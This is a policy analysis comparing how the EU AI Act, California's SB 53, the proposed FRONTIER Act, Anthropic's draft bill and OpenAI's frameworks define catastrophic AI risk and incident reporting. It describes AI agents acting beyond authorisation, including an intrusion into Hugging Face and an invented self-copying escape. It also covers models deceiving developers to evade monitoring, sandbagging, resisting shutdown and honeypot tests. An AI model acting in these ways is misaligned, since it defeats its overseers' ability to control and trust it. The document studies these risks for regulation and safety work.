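Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for many developers, objected to the list for nearly opposite reasons. They thought it gave too much space to remote dangers. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the most likely systemic harm would come from companies using immature AI on a huge scale without intending any damage. It compared this to the global computer outage that followed a failure at CrowdStrike, a security company, and proposed a category for inappropriate deployment in critical settings. The researchers suspected that the first draft's list followed the priorities of a few large developers because those developers were willing to accept them.

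Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted only cyber offence among the third draft's four risks, because developers could test for it against concrete scenarios. It considered the evidence on biological weapons and manipulation too weak, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario". It argued that large companies could always produce some test results on these subjects, but small developers who rely on shared research had no accepted way to show that they had been careful.

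The cost to small developers is a fair concern, though Hugging Face has an interest in raising it because many of them use its site. It also doubted that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, because small teams were already building very capable models. Its dismissal of loss of control is less convincing now. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems may or may not meet the code's definition, but AI agents have now acted beyond what their developer authorised.

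Critics on both sides wanted more attention to ordinary use. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models with car engines, which regulators check for safety once instead of certifying every vehicle built around them. The comparison supports regulating models as well as products. It also shows the harm in dropping discrimination as a risk category, because a biased model passes its bias to every product built on it, much as a defective engine affects every car that uses it.

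### A hiring tool under both classifications

Suppose a company in Lyon sells a tool that ranks job applicants and is built on another company's frontier model. The tool evaluates people's likely performance, so it is high-risk and the exemption in Article 6 can't apply. Training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model belongs to the systemic-risk class. Once the high-risk rules start to apply, the main duties will be as follows.

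| Company | Duties under the grading by use | Duties under the class for models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | None for this tool, unless it also sells the tool | Test the model, assess systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| The tool's maker | Manage risks, check its data for bias, allow for human oversight, show that the tool complies | None, unless it changes the model substantially |
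| An employer using the tool | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep logs, inform applicants | None |

Now suppose that the tool recommends interviews for 20 per cent of the men who apply and 15 per cent of equally qualified women. Each of 400 employers receives 40 applications, half of them from women. A typical employer invites four men and three women, which could easily be chance. Across all 400 employers, 8,000 women have applied, and the number who miss an interview is:

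8,000 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 400

The tool's maker could find this difference by testing its product, and the duty to manage risks should lead it to do so. The fault is harder to correct if it comes from the underlying model. CDT notes that the maker must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. The maker could remove names from the applications, but the model might still infer an applicant's sex from a mention of a women's football club or a career break.

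CDT also argues that the duty to check data for bias has no effect unless the same company provides both the model and the tool. This claim seems too strong, because the tool's maker must also check any data it uses to train or test its own product. But it can't inspect the model developer's training data, and the third draft required the developer to share little information about that data. Private employers usually don't have to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment, because that duty falls mainly on public bodies and a few kinds of private service.

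The model's developer is best placed to correct the fault for everyone, but its compulsory assessment covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. It must consider discrimination when it looks for further risks, but may conclude that the problem isn't specific to advanced models. In that case, no company has a clear duty under the Act to fix the model itself. The tool's maker could still refuse to buy the model, or make a correction a condition of the contract, if it has enough bargaining power.

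Small changes to the example would alter the tool's classification by use but not the class of the model. If the tool also inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews, it would probably be illegal. If it only put CVs into a common format, it might be exempt. If an employer instead asked a general chatbot to rank its applicants, the employer might take on the duties of a provider, because it would be giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose that its maker never intended. This rule closes a gap that the medical schemes leave open for general chatbots, but few employers are likely to know about the rule.

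### Enforcement since August 2026

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

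These powers apply whether or not a company has signed the code, though the Commission can take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. A contested case would therefore probably take much longer than the two months since August, and early enforcement is likely to consist mostly of requests for information. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

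The classification depends heavily on whether officials can judge the tests and tiers that companies send them. In their 2025 statement, the code's drafters praised the AI Office's technical staff but thought it had far too few of them. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole, with better pay and faster hiring. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier developments. That is a serious weakness because the legal class depends on what the most advanced models can do.

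## California's SB 53 and the threshold of 50 casualties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk, while the EU AI Act doesn't quantify how large a systemic risk has to be. Under SB 53, a risk can be catastrophic if it could result in death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Members of Congress have since used the same numbers in a federal bill.

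SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, but it doesn't prohibit any model. Its definition of catastrophic risk determines most of what developers have to cover. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

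The definition also helps determine which whistleblowers the law protects. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law covers certain employees who reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules. An engineer who feared that a model might kill 30 people, but knew of no broken rule, would have to rely on California's older whistleblower laws.

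### The definition, part by part

Under the text of the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk must meet several conditions to count as catastrophic.

The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't define these words or give a probability. If a developer's staff estimated that a model had a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of helping somebody kill at least 50 people, the developer would have to judge for itself whether that risk was material. Britain's Health and Safety Executive would call that frequency intolerable for a major industrial site.

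The developer's work on a frontier model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This work includes developing, storing, using and deploying it, so the risk that somebody steals a model from the company's servers can count. The model need not be the main cause. If a group already has a laboratory and a dangerous pathogen, and a model solves the one production problem they couldn't solve, the model has probably contributed materially.

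The harm must meet a threshold for either casualties or property damage. The casualty threshold is "more than 50 people", counting deaths and serious injuries together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. The law doesn't define a serious injury. Summaries often leave out injuries. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* refers to "more than fifty deaths", and so does the Assembly committee's synopsis. A gas leak that killed four people and seriously injured 60 would meet the law's threshold but fall far below the one in these summaries.

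The property test is separate from the casualty test, so an attack with 45 casualties and $950 million of damage meets neither. Dividing one threshold by the other gives a rough exchange rate:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = $20,000,000 per casualty

The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts used a rate of only $100,000 in damage per death. By comparison, SB 53 makes it much harder for a risk to qualify through financial damage than through casualties.

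All the harm has to arise from "a single incident", and the model has to be involved in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

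Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both the large harm and one of these three routes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead lists the casualty threshold and the three routes as four alternatives. On that reading, a model that briefly ignored a user's command to stop could pose a catastrophic risk without any prospect of hurting anyone.

The routes treat misuse unevenly. A model that helps terrorists make a nerve agent is covered even if the terrorists direct every step, but the second route covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful supervision. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital network and approved each command, the attack would fall outside that route even if it killed 500 patients.

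### What the law excludes

The law excludes some risks that meet these conditions, including those from information that is publicly accessible in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). If a chatbot recites a page from a chemistry textbook, the developer isn't responsible for the risk from that page. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model combines information scattered across 30 public papers into instructions. The Assembly committee contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that could guide them through making a new one. On that reasoning, the combined instructions aren't in a similar form to the papers, and the exclusion wouldn't apply.

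The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore leave out of its framework the risk that a US army unit lawfully uses its model to plan a cyberattack that kills 300 people. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

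Falls in share prices don't count as property damage either. In the hypothetical trading failure from an earlier section, the stock market lost $900 billion in 20 minutes, but none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

### How 100 became 50

The casualty threshold was originally higher. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill with a threshold of more than 100 people and defends this as a "high threshold" that would capture only the most dire situations. It ends with the text of amendments, agreed to by the bill's author, Senator Wiener, that lower the number to 50.

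The committee explained other changes at length, including a revenue threshold for developers and faster reporting in emergencies, but gave no reason for lowering the casualty threshold to 50. Its September analysis uses 50 and drops the remark about a high threshold. The record therefore doesn't show whether legislators had evidence for the lower number, took it from another field or settled on it in negotiation. The British criterion for industrial sites also uses 50 deaths, but the committee's analyses don't mention it.

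Halving the casualty threshold broadened the category, but other changes that summer narrowed it, as did changes to the list of incidents that developers must report.

| Subject | Bill before the July hearing | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Harm counted together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
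| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |

The July amendments combined the lower threshold of 50 with the broader wording about schemes and courses of conduct. Under that version, a fraudster's model that drove 60 victims to their deaths one by one might have crossed the threshold. Legislators removed the broader wording by September. The committee says they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but the record contains no reason for halving the number of casualties.

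For a developer testing a model in advance, there is probably little difference between a threshold of 50 casualties and one of 100. Tests measure whether a model can help make a nerve agent, but the number of people the agent would kill depends on where somebody releases it and on the ventilation. A model that could contribute to 60 casualties could usually contribute to 120. The exact threshold matters more after an incident, when officials can count the casualties.

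### What developers must report

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for the events that frontier developers must report. There are four kinds:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
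4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A single injury is enough to meet the casualty threshold for the third kind, loss of control. If a model that nobody could stop opened a factory gate and broke one worker's wrist, its developer would have to report the incident. If the same model did $800 million of damage to the factory but hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control. An earlier version of the bill covered such damage, but legislators removed property from this item.

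SB 53 does not define "loss of control." A developer that used the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* might report only cases in which regaining control was impossible or extremely costly, while one that used the definition in the EU's code of practice would also report a case in which a model ignored a single instruction and injured someone.

Only the fourth kind can apply when nobody has been harmed. It requires the model to deceive its own developer, so deceiving a customer or another company isn't enough. The deception must undermine controls or monitoring, and someone must judge that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer normally makes that judgement first, because it holds the records.

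Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Business groups objected that a company might not know all the facts in 15 days, but the law lets developers correct a report later. The public can also report incidents, although officials don't have to review these reports.

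### Five invented events

The conditions are clearer when applied to events. Each event here involves a frontier model and harm that its developer could have foreseen.

- **51 injured**: an agent that nobody is supervising breaks into a water company's control system and releases chlorine gas. It seriously injures 51 people, and nobody dies.
- **60 separate deaths**: over a year, an unsupervised agent breaks into 60 people's insulin pumps in 60 unconnected attacks. Each attack kills one person.
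- **$900 million lost**: an unsupervised agent steals $900 million from a bank's customers in one night.
- **A harmless escape**: a model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented servers abroad and runs there for two weeks. It damages nothing and hurts nobody.
- **200 deaths from bad advice**: after a faulty update, a medical chatbot tells heart patients to stop taking an essential drug. In one weekend 200 of them die.

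| Event | Enough harm in one incident? | Route | Catastrophic risk? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 injured | Yes | Cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
| 60 separate deaths | No | Cyberattack | Probably not | Yes, if the deaths came from a loss of control |
| $900 million lost | No | Theft | No | Probably not |
| Harmless escape | No | Evading control | Depends on what the copy could have done | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
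| 200 deaths from bad advice | Yes | None | No | No |

If one of the 51 people had only a bruise, there would be 50 serious injuries, one short of the threshold. The developer might still have to report the event as a loss of control, because that category includes any bodily injury. The event might also count as catastrophic on a different reading, because the law defines a risk rather than an outcome, and a gas release that injured 50 people might easily have injured 500. The text is unclear on whether a catastrophic risk has "materialised" when the actual harm falls short of the threshold.

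How SB 53 classifies the insulin-pump attacks depends on what counts as a "single incident". A prosecutor might argue that a year of attacks by one agent is one incident, but legislators removed the phrase that would have supported this argument most directly. The duty to report the deaths depends on whether people had lost control of the agent. If a murderer had told the agent to attack the pumps, it would have been obeying its user, and the developer might not have to report any of the 60 deaths.

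The thefts injured nobody and fell $100 million short of the law's damage threshold. The developer would have to report them only if the agent had also deceived it in the way the fourth category describes.

The escape uses one of the law's three routes but does no harm, while the bad medical advice kills 200 people, four times the threshold, without using any of them. Faulty advice isn't a weapon or a cyberattack, and the chatbot didn't evade anyone's control. The law's list of crimes also doesn't include negligence, although SB 1047 covered unsupervised conduct that would be gross negligence if a person did it. The victims' families could still sue, and medical regulators might act, but SB 53 would not require the developer to report the deaths to the state.

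That result is defensible if the law is meant to find dangers that no other authority looks for, but harder to defend if people read "catastrophic risk" as a list of the worst things AI might do.

### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill. The RAISE Act's original version was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. But harm that another person did with a model would have counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor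 in the harm, and the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities and could reasonably have been prevented.

These provisions are the original terms of New York's law, which the state has since amended and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its own bill, SB 315, shortly before the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares state laws with a federal draft. Singer and colleagues say in their report on implementing SB 53 that it inspired similar frameworks in both states.

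The federal bill closest to SB 53 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors. It keeps SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, its single-incident requirement and most of its exclusions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the same compute threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations.

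Several smaller changes matter more than the shared numbers. The weapons route includes "cyber" weapons, so it could cover the attack on the hospital network, even though a criminal approved every command. Loss of control is a critical safety incident even if it hurts no one, and so is unauthorised access to a model's weights. The invented escape would therefore be reportable whether or not it involved deception.

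*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. According to the post, the bill covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. This would give officials many more near misses to study, but it might also give them many trivial reports, because the bill doesn't define loss of control either.

The bill goes beyond disclosure as well. Licensed independent organisations would check whether the very largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 2,000 people:

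0.001 × 2,000 = 2 expected deaths a year

If hospitals use the same model to save 50 lives a year, a simple calculation favours keeping it. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is an estimate, and if it were too low by a factor of 100, the calculation would favour withdrawing the model.

The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This limit makes sense if ordinary models soon exceed the current thresholds. If smaller models become dangerous, as Newsom warned they might when he vetoed SB 1047, officials would need a new law to include them.

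### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been showing members of Congress its own draft of a federal AI safety law. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft is based on the proposals the company made in June in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

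Under the draft, the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion determine when the government can stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

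| Question | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm? | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | The same | The same |
| By which routes? | Four kinds of weapon, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, evading control | The same, plus cyber weapons | Biological weapon, cyberattack, evading control |
| Must developers report a harmless escape? | Only with deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, if the model gains access to outside systems |
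| Can the government stop a model? | Not under this law | Yes, on a written finding by the Commerce Department | Yes, with a judge's order |
| Status in November 2026 | In force | Introduced in the House | Private draft |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argued that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill a few people or do less than $1 billion of damage, and that the draft did not cover harms such as AI-powered fraud. The first complaint is too broad, because developers would still have to test their models, publish the results and let outsiders evaluate them. But it is right that the government could not block such a model. If evaluators found that criminals would probably use a model to shut down a hospital next week, killing about 20 patients, Commerce could not obtain an order under the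 draft to block it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to this and other criticisms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that the threshold didn't release companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. But he thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" to make the national standard as strong as possible.

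The defence from California law is weak because SB 53 uses the number for a different purpose, to define what developers must study and disclose. A developer testing for large disasters will usually find out about smaller ones too. Anthropic's draft uses the number to limit what a judge can order. Commerce would have to show that a particular model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 casualties. The expected number of casualties would be in dispute, and most of the evidence would come from evaluators whom the developer pays.

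Cimino's point about other tools is also hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by other agencies. Liability and export controls would remain, but neither stops a model quickly.

Mowshowitz rejects the draft for broader reasons. He accepts that the thresholds were always a compromise between people who wanted them lower and companies that wanted them higher, but he thinks the incidents of summer 2026 have changed what Congress could pass. He also wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

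The case for involving a judge first is that an administration could use an emergency power against a company it dislikes, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says in remarks Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock considers the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. CFO Dive reports that the Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model on its own written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has a direct interest in this question because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA.

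The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. In its June framework, Anthropic had argued that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was "a strong federal law". Cimino says the company will revise this part of the draft to clarify the states' remaining role. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, California could lose some of its own reporting rules, and its officials would learn about incidents only if the federal rules were at least as broad.

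### The first year

Outsiders can't yet tell how well SB 53's categories work. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. If those disclosures are complete, no incident has yet met the main threshold, and any reports to the state were made under the categories for loss of control, stolen model weights and deception.

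Singer and colleagues, writing in November 2026, say California still has to settle basic questions, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That will be difficult under the present definitions, because a developer that loses $900 million of other people's money, or loses track of a model for two weeks, does not necessarily have to report it.

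## OpenAI's risk categories and capability thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, but each developer grades its own models. OpenAI has two such frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Under both, OpenAI grades a model mainly by what it can do, because the company has to choose safeguards before the model has hurt anyone.

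### Which capabilities OpenAI tracks

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If those terms mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, the thresholds are 40 times SB 53's for casualties and 200 times SB 53's for economic damage. OpenAI says it set the thresholds high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

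OpenAI regularly tests for a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible**: there is an identifiable chain of causes from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable**: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe**: the harm could reach the threshold above.
- **Net new**: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
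- **Instantaneous or irremediable**: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

The hypothetical medical chatbot whose bad advice killed 200 heart patients would not meet the severity criterion. Gradual disempowerment would probably not meet the measurability criterion, since no test of a single model measures it. A drawback of requiring measurability is that a danger can stay off the main list just because nobody knows how to test for it.

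Three capabilities meet all five criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts five others in "research categories", where it is still working on tests or on the account of how harm would happen:

- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, which means doing worse in a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources
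- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

The first four can all contribute to loss of control, so in 2025 OpenAI considered much of that subject too immature for its main list.

Persuasion was a main category in the first version of the framework, from December 2023, but OpenAI dropped it in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change as the company no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that needing society's help does not excuse the developer. He also used OpenAI's o3 model to evaluate the argument. Its output described the reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing"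 and included a recommendation to make persuasion at least a research category.

### High and Critical

Each tracked capability has two thresholds. A capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
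| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

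One sign of a Critical level of self-improvement would be progress at five times the speed of 2024, sustained for several months. For example, a new generation of model that would have taken 20 weeks in 2024 would take four. OpenAI is concerned that new risks would appear faster than people could find and control them.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability, and adequate security while it develops one. A High capability in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model acting on its own before OpenAI uses it widely in-house. For a Critical capability, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In 2025 the framework did not yet specify these safeguards, and in all three categories it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

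### From test scores to a grade

OpenAI first uses automated tests, and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. To imitate a determined attacker, it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and gives it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to bring them out.

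A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. It then weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse that decision.

The safeguards then have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives no number for what is sufficient, whereas aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each class of failure. The company can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions would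 limit a race to the bottom but would not necessarily stop one, because each company could lower its safeguards to just above the level of the company before it.

### The second framework's tiers

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document incorporates much of the older one and adds what the laws require, including a far lower threshold for harm. Its definition of systemic risk covers a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

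The figures come from SB 53, but OpenAI's version leaves out serious injuries. Its broader definition might still cover an incident that mainly injured people, because the figures are only examples.

The framework addresses the four risks that the EU's code of practice specifies. It has three tiers each for cyber offence and weapons, and the upper two closely match the older High and Critical thresholds. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, but the framework is only a public summary of what OpenAI prepares under the code.

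Loss of control does have tiers, although OpenAI considers most of this material exploratory too.

| Tier | What the model can do | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios" | Finishes well-defined coding tasks, and underperforms slightly on a test when told to |
| 2 | Has an impact "broadly equivalent to an expert human", and can evade many methods of detection | Completes whole software projects, and hides flaws that survive expert review |
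| 3 | Surpasses the best experts, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control" | Carries out long plans unnoticed, and gains resources despite active countermeasures |

OpenAI places a model in a tier using automated tests, expert attempts to provoke bad behaviour, outside evaluations and "holistic judgment". The public document gives no scores that separate one tier from the next.

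The tiers combine skill at work with skill at hiding intentions, but a model can have one without the other. For example, a model might outperform every human programmer but always state its intentions openly in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. It would fit Tier 3 on competence but Tier 1 on openness, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them.

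A clean monitoring record also can't distinguish a Tier 3 model from a harmless one, because a model that can evade all monitoring would be expected to have a clean record too. OpenAI partly addresses this by assuming the worse case when it is unsure, and it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

The tiers describe a model's ability, which is only one of the 2026 safety report's three conditions for an active loss of control. A model could reach Tier 3 without ever trying to escape, or ignore a command to stop while still at Tier 1.

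### How Astra became "Critical"

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI graded Critical. The company had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only in February 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Grade in cybersecurity | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Tightens security, pauses Astra work that does not meet the new standard, and monitors all of Astra's work as an agent |
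| 18 August | Critical not ruled out | Reports a two-week pause in some training, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Critical not ruled out | Restarts the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Critical | Judges the safeguards sufficient for release, with limits on advanced cyber work |

The first step followed a few days of internal tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the results and expert assessments were strong enough that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. This is a weaker claim than saying it had, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the assessment was preliminary.

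OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final grade. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score could partly reflect material Astra had seen in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model with a High grade, and during it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

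Experts also gave Astra harder targets. It assembled an attack on a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On a well-protected operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These are serious abilities, but the Critical threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few pieces of software, so OpenAI had to generalise from them. That seems reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the hardest targets to attack, though how many systems are enough to meet the threshold is open to argument.

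#### What the grade changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's new monitoring. Detectors check a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company was responding both to Astra's grade and to its own agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July.

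For the release, OpenAI had to guard against criminals who use Astra and against Astra acting without authorisation. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts of this kind, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Refusals are therefore not enough without the other layers, which include separate detectors and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. Real attempts are not independent, and most attackers are probably less skilled than OpenAI's testers, so the true figure could be much lower, though it could be higher for a persistent expert.

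To measure unauthorised action, OpenAI placed tempting targets called "honeypots" in a simulated test. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that Astra's true rate is zero. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The grade could also affect ordinary users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

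OpenAI can still release a model that it rates Critical. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Finding these flaws helps Mozilla fix them, but the same ability would help an attacker who found them first.

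#### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and gave the model its Critical grade under the 2025 version.

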